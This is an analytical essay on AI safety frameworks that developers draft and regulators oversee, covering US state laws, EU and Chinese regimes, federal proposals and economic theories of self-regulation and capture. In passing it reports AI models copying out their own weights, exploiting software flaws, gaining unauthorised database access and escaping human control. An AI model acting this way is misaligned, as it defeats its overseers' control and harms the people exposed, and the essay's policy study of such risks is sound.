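# AI safety frameworks written by developers and approved by regulators: incentives, delay and evasion

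## What developer-drafted safety frameworks are and who checks them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. These developers train frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems of their day. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Several laws now require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework, though the developers still choose most of the wording.

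Developers began writing safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In May 2024 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to governments to publish a framework. California made frameworks a legal requirement in September 2025, followed by New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. The European Union imposes the duty through the AI Act and its Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply.

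Developers influenced the rules well before any official reviewed a framework, and the laws stayed close to what companies were already doing. The Washington think tank CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found four duties in all of them: write a framework, publish at least part of it, assess each model's risks, and reduce those risks. CSIS also found that the most demanding state bills failed, while milder ones that mirrored industry practice became law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains that requirement. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, according to a legal note on Mondaq, released a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws on the day the Illinois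 House passed it.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks start with a list of dangers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, sets out the lists the law prescribes. In California, a large developer must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous cyberattacks; AI systems that commit crimes such as murder or theft on their own; and AI systems that evade their developers' or users' control. The EU Code shares the weapons, cyber and loss-of-control categories, but leaves out autonomous crime and adds harmful manipulation.

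US law also covers only large-scale harm. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk means death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. CSIS notes that the European definition is broader and includes disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental damage. A framework that satisfies a US state could therefore leave out harms that the EU expects it to cover.

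For each danger, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that applied in May 2025, set one threshold where a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. That month Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached this threshold. It released the model with automated filters that block answers useful for building such weapons, and with tighter protection of the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy.

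The example depends on a test that can show whether a model has reached the threshold, so frameworks also describe how the developer runs its evaluations. The EU Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release and, where security allows, access to a version with most of its guardrails removed. The rest of a typical framework covers governance: who decides on a release, how staff can object, what happens after an incident, and when the company revises the document.

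US state laws mostly specify the topics a framework must cover and let the developer set the thresholds. California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer approaches risk assessment, security and other topics. Two developers could set very different thresholds for the same danger and both comply. New York's law, according to Kodama and Chen, requires more detail than California's. The EU Code sets more substantive requirements. A developer that signs it must define which attackers its security will keep out, including at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The Code counts a model that copies out its own weights as an insider threat.

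### Four degrees of public control

The arrangements below run from the weakest form of government control over developer-drafted safety frameworks to the strongest.

- Publication. The developer must make the framework public. Anyone can read it and complain about it, but no one outside the company has the job of judging it.
- Compliance review. An auditor or official checks whether the developer follows its framework, good or bad.
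- Adequacy review. A reviewer judges whether the framework itself is good enough.
- Approval. The framework has no legal effect until a regulator accepts it.

Suppose a framework allows a developer to release a model after two days of testing whether it can help people make biological weapons. If the developer only has to publish the framework, outside experts can call the testing inadequate, but the developer can ignore them. A reviewer who checks only compliance would have to pass the developer if it did test for two days. A reviewer who judges whether the framework is adequate could find two days too short, but may only have the power to recommend a change. If a regulator must approve the framework, the two-day rule takes effect only once the regulator agrees to it, and a fallback rule governs the developer until then.

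Adequacy review and approval both require judging the quality of the framework, so both need reviewers who understand frontier models. They differ in who bears the consequences of delay. When the reviewer is slow, a developer under adequacy review continues under its own text, while the outcome for one awaiting approval depends on the fallback rule.

### Where each regime stands

The table places seven regimes on this scale as they stood in early December 2026.

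| Regime | Who writes | Who reads | What the reader can do | Degree of control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer | Public; attorney general | Attorney general can sue over a breach | Publication, with promises enforceable afterwards | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Public; state oversight office; attorney general | Much as in California | Publication, with promises enforceable afterwards | In force from 1 January 2027 |
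| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Public; outside auditor; attorney general | Auditor reports; attorney general can seek penalties | Compliance review | Signed July 2026; audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer, to the Code's specification | European AI Office, part of the Commission | Demand information and model access; require safer measures | Adequacy review, after adoption | Enforceable since August 2026 |
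| China's pre-launch filing | Provider assesses itself against state criteria | Cyberspace Administration and its local offices | Refuse registration and so block a public launch | Approval, of a service and not of a framework | In force since August 2023 |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Developer, above a federal minimum | Outside auditor; licensed verifier; Commerce Department | Report and recommend; Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency | Compliance review and adequacy review | Introduced July 2026; under revision |
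| White House accord | Company | Internal team; outside auditor; board committee | Report within the company | Voluntary compliance review | Signed September 2026; not law |

California's SB 53 holds large developers to the safety frameworks they write themselves. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, according to the statute as quoted by Kodama and Chen. If it breaks the framework, the state can seek a civil penalty. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but the law doesn't assign any official to decide whether a framework is good enough. A developer can therefore lower its legal risk by promising less or promising it vaguely, and the main check on this is the opinion of people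 who read the published framework. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

The RAISE Act follows the same pattern but requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she announced a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Illinois is the first state to add a yearly audit by an independent third party. Mondaq dates both the framework duty and the audits from 1 January 2028, while Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new rules, gives that year only for the audits. The three laws are similar enough that a developer can write one framework for all of them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three, describes them as legislation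 on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU regime covers more models because its threshold, 10^25 operations, is ten times lower. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's safety and security chapter, which commits them to write a framework of the kind it describes and give it to the AI Office within five business days of adopting it. Meta declined to sign. Developers that don't sign must show that they comply with the act by other adequate means, and the Commission's guidelines warn that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. In either case, the Commission can ask whether the measures are good enough, because the act itself requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risk. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can call for the developer to mitigate the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.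 This amounts to reviewing the framework's adequacy after it is already in use.

China's system comes closest to approval, although it deals with a different kind of document. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a provider whose service is open to the public and could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration and its provincial offices examine the assessment and test the service, and the provider waits for registration before opening it to the public. The state writes the criteria. For example, a 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. These criteria deal mainly with unlawful or politically sensitive content, discrimination and data handling, and much less with catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The Chinese case shows that a government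 can make launch depend on a company's own assessment, but it offers little evidence of how well officials could judge a company's plan for catastrophic risks.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act would bring adequacy review into US law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill defines a large developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Large developers would have to publish a framework, follow it and pay for a yearly compliance audit. The Commerce Department would first set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

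The bill adds a second reviewer for very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. This reviewer is an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department would license to assess developers. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the framework, and the company's practice under it, keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill treats risk as acceptable if mitigation is good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that can persuade the IVO that the benefits are very large could therefore pass this test with a higher level of risk.

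The framework would stay in effect after an adverse report. The developer would have fourteen days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to state whether that is enough. The bill leaves later regulations to specify when corrective action becomes compulsory. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

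The advocacy group ARI objects that the bill leaves the decision to release a dangerous model with the developer. The emergency power only partly answers this objection, because it requires a finding of imminent danger and the developer alone makes ordinary release decisions. ARI also objects that the market for private verifiers will take years to build, while the bill as introduced would override state laws at once. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the override clause as a bar on "new substantive obligations" from states in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

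Trahan has since changed her position. Her outline of 19 November would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law would and override only the weaker ones, but no bill text has followed. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress.

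The states have prepared for a federal law. All three statutes let a developer meet certain state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains.

### What the White House accord commits companies to

Until Congress acts, federal policy relies on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord. The companies promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

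Under the accord, the outside auditor checks only whether controls and monitoring "are operating as intended", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The company decides what is intended, so the auditor is checking compliance with the company's own standard. The accord's four layers do not require companies to publish a framework or report to a public authority. An outsider gets less from the accord than from California's SB 53, even though that law does not require an auditor. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

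### Whether any framework needs prior approval

No US or EU law in force requires approval before a safety framework takes legal effect. In California, New York and Illinois, a framework binds the developer once the developer publishes it. In the EU, a framework applies once the developer adopts it, and the AI Office reads it afterwards. The FRONTIER Act would not change this, because its IVOs would assess frameworks already in effect.

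Several arrangements resemble regulatory approval of a developer's framework but do not amount to it. The AI Act refers to an "approved code of practice", but the authorities approve the shared document that tells developers what a framework should contain, not each company's framework. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a large developer to build or run a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. That statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, and involves no judgement on safety.

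Other schemes examine models rather than developers' frameworks. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). Officials also call this arrangement a framework, but it is the government's own procedure for examining models. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. The order expressly rules out using the arrangement for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

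The American AI Security Act, a November 2026 bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require AI models to be examined. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model before release, possibly extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This would be close to approval for models, but a regulator with that power could stop a dangerous release and still have no say over the thresholds, tests and procedures that the developer uses for everything else it builds.

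Evidence on how approval works for a firm's whole safety plan therefore has to come from outside AI. The operator of an underground coal mine in the United States must write a plan for holding up the roof and get a federal official's approval for it. Large banks must write resolution plans, which set out how they could fail without wrecking the financial system, and regulators review them. The comparison is limited because mining engineers have studied roof falls for more than a century, while developers and governments are still working out how to measure what a frontier model can do. But like a mine operator or a bank, an AI developer knows its own operations better than the reviewer does and pays for whatever it promises.

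### Three terms, and the questions that follow

In the literature on regulation, enforced self-regulation is a system in which each firm writes its own rules, the state approves them, and breaking them is an offence. Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan for a risk and manage it, but lets the firm choose the measures. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry uses its influence to steer regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's.

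The three state laws combine management-based regulation with part of enforced self-regulation. The developer writes its own rules and can be penalised for breaking them, but the state doesn't have to approve them first. Whether to require approval is an open policy question, and the answer depends partly on the risk of regulatory capture. Approval would give a weak framework official standing, and the developer could later cite it in its own defence. But without the power to refuse a framework, a regulator has little leverage over a developer that promises too little.

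A developer may well know best which tests work on its models, so letting it draft the framework is not in itself regulatory capture. But it gives the party with the most to lose from strict rules the first say on three matters.

A developer that writes the rules it must follow gains from high thresholds, vague words such as "appropriate", and commitments that no outsider can check.

A firm has little reason to finish its draft if it can operate freely during the review. If it cannot operate until the review ends, it has every reason to press for a quick decision on a draft with little detail.

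How does compliance change when a firm wrote the rule it must follow, knows where the rule is loose, and can propose changing it once it becomes expensive?

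## Deciding who should write the rules

In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite set out the main case for letting firms draft their own rules. He had interviewed more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies, as well as government officials. He concluded that governments could never pay for enough inspectors to police business properly, and that it was naive to trust companies to police themselves. Under his proposal, the state would approve each company's own rules and could prosecute breaches. Citizens' groups would comment on each draft before the agency decided, and the company would pay for most of the checking.

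Ten years later, Ayres and Braithwaite returned to the proposal in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) and gave unions and campaign groups a larger part in it. Their main arguments hardly changed. They held that a company can write rules that fit its business and revise them quickly, and that it will take the rules more seriously because it wrote them.

### The case for company drafting

Braithwaite uses accounting as an example of fitting rules to the firm. Most countries required companies to publish "true and fair" accounts, but prosecutors struggled to enforce the phrase because a company could always find an eminent accountant to defend its methods. A single detailed law would have suited neither a backyard business nor a multinational. If each company wrote its own accounting rules and an agency approved them, the rules could be precise and a breach would be easy to prove.

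A legislature can't easily name the right test for an AI model that doesn't exist yet, so it uses vague words like "appropriate". A developer can name the test, the pass mark and the date, but may choose not to.

Braithwaite also argued that rules should be stricter for some firms than for others, borrowing the reasoning from the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser. A company compares the cost of obeying a standard with the expected cost of disobeying it, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. As the standard tightens, the cost of obeying rises while the expected penalty stays about the same. Suppose the expected penalty is $2 million, and a new standard would cost a modern plant $1 million and an old plant $3 million. The modern plant would comply, but the old one would risk the penalty. Under a looser rule that cost the old plant $1.5 million, both plants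 would make some improvement.

These arguments for tailored rules are weaker for AI than for industry at large. Braithwaite was thinking of firms as different as a self-employed chemicals wholesaler and DuPont. The largest AI developers number about a dozen at most, train similar models and test them for the same few dangers, so a regulator could much more easily write one rule for all of them. The reasoning about penalties also supports raising the penalty as much as it supports loosening the rule.

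The argument from speed is stronger. When researchers discover a new industrial carcinogen, an agency writing a rule for every industry can spend years answering objections. Under Braithwaite's scheme, every company would have to write stricter rules immediately. The agency would still have to argue with the reluctant ones, but the rest would already be following their new rules. An agency could also let one drug company replace an old quality test with a better method without worrying that every other company would demand the same exemption. Frontier models change within months, so a rule that takes years to write could cover systems that nobody uses any more. But a company that can tighten its rules quickly can usually loosen them quickly too, unless someone outside the company controls the changes.

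Braithwaite's evidence on commitment came mostly from his interviews. An executive at an international drug company in Australia told him that if the firm fudged a research result, the health department was responsible for finding out. An American executive described passing hard safety decisions to the Food and Drug Administration because the company's own staff couldn't agree. Braithwaite expected managers to find it harder to dismiss a rule as stupid if they had written it. He cited organisational research showing that people carried out decisions better when they had helped make them. He conceded that the effect would weaken when an agency vetoed a company's first draft and insisted on something stricter, so the gain in commitment is largest when the regulator changes little.

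### What Braithwaite conceded

The most serious objection is that companies would write rules that help them evade the law. Braithwaite wrote that there "can be no satisfactory answer to this criticism". He expected many companies to slip provisions past the agency, because their lawyers would spend longer on each draft than any official could. He replied that long, complicated general laws are even easier to evade, and that only evidence could settle which problem is worse. Ayres and Braithwaite repeated the passage in 1992, still without that evidence. As a partial remedy, they added a strict default rule for any company that fails to produce an acceptable draft.

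Approval also takes up the agency's time. US mine safety officials told Braithwaite that most mine plans took one person a couple of days to approve, although an unusual plan could take up to thirty. He took this as a sign that the burden was manageable. But about 90 per cent of the dust-control plans were questionnaires that the agency had supplied and the companies had filled in, so approval was quick partly because the government had already written most of the plan.

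Another weakness is that approving rules firm by firm can keep the public out. Braithwaite noted that national campaigners are more likely to fight a lax national pollution standard than a lax permit for one factory. Mining was a partial exception, because miners' own safety depends on the plan for supporting the roof. Officials told him that protests by local miners had sometimes forced the agency to withdraw its approval of a roof plan. But he thought even local bargaining over coal dust in the air was too dangerous. He wanted a national limit that no company could negotiate, and said that any mine unable to meet it should close.

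Few people are in the miners' position when a developer drafts a safety framework. Someone who could die in an attack planned with an AI model has no particular connection to the developer and cannot know which threshold matters. The developer's employees understand the risk best, but they depend on the company for their pay. Braithwaite's reasoning about coal dust therefore suggests that government should set the outer limits on catastrophic risk, even if developers write the procedures for staying within them.

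Ayres and Braithwaite also accepted that government inspectors sometimes do better than a company's own inspectors. One reason was that inspectors who move between firms can carry good ideas from the best to the worst, as the two had seen in nursing homes. An official who reads every developer's framework could do the same for AI, whereas a developer sees its competitors' published text but little of how they apply it.

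### Why an industry body does just enough

Braithwaite used the National Association of Securities Dealers, the body through which American stockbrokers regulated themselves, to show how much more checking an industry could do than a government. The association inspected 45 per cent of its members in 1968. The following year the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, inspected 5.5 per cent of the dealers who didn't belong to the association.

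DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, used the same association as an example and reached a less reassuring conclusion. In their economic model, customers hire agents, such as brokers, who can cheat them. The agents compete for customers but also belong to an industry body that decides how often to investigate and how heavily to punish. The body aims to make its members better off.

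A simplified example shows why the body would choose to investigate too little. Suppose a broker can gain $100 by cheating a customer. If an investigation catches the broker, it pays a $200 fine and loses the profit it would have made from serving the customer honestly. The broker stays honest as long as:

chance of investigation × (fine + honest profit) ≥ gain from cheating

1. If the body investigates half of all deals, the fine alone deters cheating, because 0.5 × $200 = $100. Brokers can then compete until their profit falls to nothing.
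2. If the body investigates only a quarter of deals, the broker needs $200 of honest profit to lose, because 0.25 × ($200 + $200) = $100. A rival can't win the customer by charging less, since a broker with less to lose would cheat.
3. Weak enforcement therefore protects brokers' profits from competition. The body prefers it, up to the point where customers would stop hiring brokers at all.
4. Now suppose the government will start its own investigations if the body covers fewer than 40 per cent of deals. The body covers exactly 40 per cent. Honest profit falls to $50, because 0.4 × ($200 + $50) = $100, and the government never has to investigate anyone.

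Customers are better off in the fourth step than in the second, even though the government has taken no visible action. The government's threat works even if its investigations would cost more than the industry's. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2016) describes a laboratory experiment whose results matched these predictions.

If developers respond to incentives in the same way, they will write frameworks about strict enough to prevent stricter rules. How strict that is depends on the point at which the regulator would step in, and on whether developers believe it would. If a regulator never intervenes, an outsider can't tell whether its threat to do so is credible or it has no standards at all.

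The problem is worse for AI than in the model. A cheated customer can stop hiring brokers, which limits how lax the industry body can be, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have been the developer's customers, so they couldn't punish it by leaving.

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty later found, in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), that an industry body's investigations can replace the reputational damage customers would otherwise inflict on a cheat, and leave customers worse off. This is a risk for any scheme in which an industry body certifies developers. Journalists and researchers who now read published frameworks might stop if the developers were certified.

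### What firms did when they wrote the plans

The most encouraging field evidence comes from American laws on toxic chemicals. Fourteen states required manufacturing plants to study their own production and plan how to prevent pollution, but did not set targets or prescribe techniques. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) compared plants under these laws with plants elsewhere, using records from about 31,000 in all. The plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent more than the others. They were also more likely to change their production so that it created less pollution. The difference lasted for about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded.

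Another study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in when states started pollution prevention programmes and also found strong evidence of an effect on toxic releases. The effect in Bennear's results may have faded because a first plan uncovers the cheap improvements, leaving fewer for later plans to find. AI developers may follow the same pattern, with the first framework prompting real changes and later ones mostly repeating earlier ones.

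The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade association, launched Responsible Care in the United States after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which a gas leak at a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt its codes on safety and pollution, but the programme had no explicit penalties for falling short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared toxic emissions at more than 3,000 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. It found that companies that polluted more were more likely to join, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. Some firms apparently joined for the reputation and left the effort to others.

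Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examines why some firms keep promises to police their own compliance. The study covered American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, including some that had made such promises. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions or already had a poor record.

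The finding about threats seems to contradict the DeMarzo model, in which the threat of government action makes self-regulation work. The two are consistent if the effect depends on the kind of threat. Regular inspection of a whole industry gives every firm a reason to keep its promises, but a firm that makes a promise because a regulator has singled it out may only want the regulator to go away.

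The clearest difference between the successes and the failure is outside pressure. The state planning laws imposed a legal duty, and plants had to report their toxic releases to a public register every year. Responsible Care members faced no penalty for doing nothing. The studies differ too much in method to show how much each kind of pressure contributed, and they all concern pollution or compliance that someone could measure regularly. AI developers have no comparable measure of catastrophic risk, so better paperwork is easy to mistake for better safety.

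### Principles first, or evidence first

Most current proposals for AI leave developers to write their own safety frameworks. The disagreement is mainly about who should write the standards those frameworks must meet, and when.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024), an early answer, proposed that governments start with broad principles for safe development, watch closely how developers interpret them, and move towards detailed rules as they learn. The best reason it gave was that nobody yet knew which detailed rules would work. The weakness was that a broad principle restrains a developer only if a capable official can tell the developer that its interpretation is wrong. The paper recognised this and called for governments to build that capacity urgently. The American states went ahead with published frameworks before they had much of that capacity.

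*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gave the state's approach its name, "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote explains that officials risk locking in rules that don't work if they act too early, and leaving the public exposed if they wait. California's SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Developers hold most of the expertise, so they design the safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, while public bodies check what they claim.

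The usual reply is that SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification, because it doesn't require anyone to review whether the frameworks are adequate. Ziosi and the other contributors partly agree, and think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also report that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. Because some of this evidence now exists, the argument for gathering evidence first is weaker.

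The people with this expertise are also scarce, and they move between employers. Since finishing their work on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives developers' incident reports. A government that wants to write its own standards will hire from the same small group.

### Government standards for developers' frameworks

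ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* sets out the main alternative. The advocacy group accepts that developers know most about the technology and should influence the standards, but argues that "input is different from authorship". A federal regulator would set minimum standards, and each developer would write a framework that meets them. The regulator would update the standards on a fixed cycle, drawing on developers' commitments, the government's own technical analysis, independent research and the results of its examinations. No update could reduce the public's margin of safety.

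ARI's best argument is that developers can now weaken their commitments whenever they like, and a minimum standard that could only be raised would stop them. The proposal also leaves more of the drafting to companies than the slogan suggests. Each developer would still choose its tests, explain why they are sufficient, and state which results would lead it to act. The government would decide whether those choices were good enough.

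One difficulty is finding officials who can make that judgement. ARI proposes dedicated funding, special hiring powers like those of the national laboratories, and a standing team to examine developers, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Another difficulty is that the regulator could raise the minimum standard when a developer demonstrates a stronger safety measure. A developer that expects this has a reason to keep its best safety work secret, unless it thinks the new requirement would hurt its competitors more.

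On 16 September, ARI (2026) and nineteen other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders asking for a law under which the government, "not AI companies", sets binding safety standards. They based this request on conduct, citing that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents, several whistleblower accounts, and a lack of openness about unreleased models that had escaped human control. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the power to go further than federal law.

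A defender of company drafting could reply that this conduct is a reason to check developers more closely, and that a dishonest company can also hide incidents from a government that writes the standards itself. The reply has some force, because a regulator that depends on developers for its information will write poor standards. But concealment also affects drafting, because a company can write a framework that avoids the subject of an incident only it knows about, and a reviewer won't know to ask. The letter leaves open how the government would get the knowledge it needs, which ARI's own proposal covers in much more detail.

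### An industry body under federal supervision

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) starts from a problem that Braithwaite's scheme doesn't solve. A developer that writes its own strict framework releases models later, and may lose customers and then investors to a competitor with a looser one. Thomas's main example is Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

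His solution is a single set of rules that the developers write together. He models it on FINRA, the successor to the dealers' association that Braithwaite admired. FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision, and every firm must belong to it. For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require the largest developers to join an industry body, probably the existing Frontier Model Forum. Each developer would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. Large rule changes would need the agency's approval after public comment. Small ones, such as an updated test, would take effect at once, and the agency could suspend them afterwards. A developer that released a model without the required tests could be fined or made to withdraw the model.

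This would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. It would also let developers discuss safety standards without breaking competition law, and the body could pay technical staff more than the government can. But it resembles the arrangement DeMarzo and colleagues analysed, and their model predicts that the body would do just enough to keep the supervising agency from intervening. Its few, powerful members could easily organise around their common interest in weak rules.

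Thomas accepts that capture is a real danger. He argues that every form of regulation faces it, that developers already lobby in private, and that an industry body would at least have to propose its rules in public. He adds that an agency could watch a dozen developers far more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers. But the agency would need enough expertise to recognise a weak rule, and Thomas justifies the industry body by saying that government lacks this expertise and has trouble hiring it. If he is right, the agency will find it hard to supervise. A government that can hire enough experts to supervise properly could probably write the minimum standards too.

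### Licensed private regulators

In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways to achieve them. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, sees the FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations as a version of this idea. His best argument for them is that technical standards written into a statute go out of date, while private specialists can revise their methods as models change. The licensed bodies could also attract former AI company engineers and insurance experts who might never work for a government.

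King expects competition to raise quality, because no developer wants a verifier that is known to be slow or incompetent, or that charges more than its rivals. But a developer choosing its own verifier has no similar reason to prefer a strict one. In King's account, strictness depends on the Commerce Department, which could revoke the licence of a verifier that did biased or shoddy work.

Thomas doubts that the government could use this power well without duplicating the private regulator's work, because officials would have to develop and run their own tests of the models to know whether the regulator was achieving the required outcome. He also criticizes California's SB 813, a pending bill under which a state commission would license private verifiers and AI companies could gain some protection from liability by using them. He argues that because companies could choose not to take part,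 the bill wouldn't stop a careless developer from undercutting a careful one.

Another version of private regulation is meant to make developers police each other. Companies that joined a certified private body would get a liability shield, and all of them could lose it if one member's safety failure led to the body losing its certification. Each member would have a reason to insist on strict rules for the others. Thomas points out that this pressure weakens in a body with few members, because a company has less to lose by leaving. Members might also help hide a failure, since they could all lose the shield if it were reported.

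## Choosing the rule that applies without an approved plan

A law that requires approval must also specify what applies to a developer without an approved framework. This fallback could be no rule at all, a rule written by the government, or a ban on operating. A stricter fallback, like the default Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, leads to stricter plans only up to a point. If the fallback is much harsher than the regulator wants, the firm can end up with the plan it would have chosen with no regulator.

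### How the fallback changes the offer

The reasoning comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), a study of American local referendums in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the official wants the largest budget the voters will pass. The voters can't propose their own figure, so they compare the official's figure with whatever the law provides if they vote no. They may accept a much larger budget than they want if a no vote would leave the school with no money, but they can refuse more safely if it would leave the school with last year's budget.

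A developer drafting a safety framework is in the official's position, except that it wants less strictness where the official wants more spending. Suppose strictness runs along a line that starts at 0, for no restrictions. The developer's ideal, *d*, is 2 and the regulator's ideal, *r*, is 8. The fallback is *q*, and the developer offers a framework of strictness *x*. The regulator accepts the offer if it is at least as close to the regulator's ideal as the fallback is:

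|x − r| ≤ |q − r|

The developer works this out in advance and offers the acceptable point nearest to 2.

| Fallback (q) | Distance from the regulator's ideal | Offers the regulator accepts | Framework that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 to 16 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 to 11 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 only | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 to 10 | 6 |
| 14 | 6 | 2 to 14 | 2 |

As the fallback rises from 2 to 8, the framework rises with it point for point. Above 8, the framework falls by one point for each point added to the fallback, until at 14 the developer gets its own ideal, as it would with no fallback rule.

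A harsh fallback also hurts the regulator. If the regulator wants a strictness of 8 and the fallback is 14, it gains nothing by refusing a framework of 2, because the framework is six points too weak and the fallback is six points too strict. Even a developer that dreads the fallback can therefore offer a weak framework, as long as it knows that the regulator would rather approve it than let the fallback apply.

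Romer and Rosenthal used the same logic to criticise a budget reform that Congress was considering in the 1970s. The bill aimed to eliminate waste by making federal programmes justify their budgets from zero at least every five years. They warned that the bill could strengthen the agencies, because Congress would not let an important programme's budget fall to zero and the agencies would know it. They argued that a fallback above zero would control spending on such programmes better.

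Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test using school districts in Oregon, which could raise a certain amount each year without a vote. The amount depended on the district's spending in 1916 and was zero in many districts. If the theory was right, districts that could raise little without a vote would spend more than similar districts that could raise a lot. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing the test when they published, so the 1978 paper contains an argument and a prediction but no measured effect.

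### Where the simple version breaks down

The model's result depends on its assumptions that plans differ only in strictness, that both sides know everything relevant, and that the developer makes a single offer.

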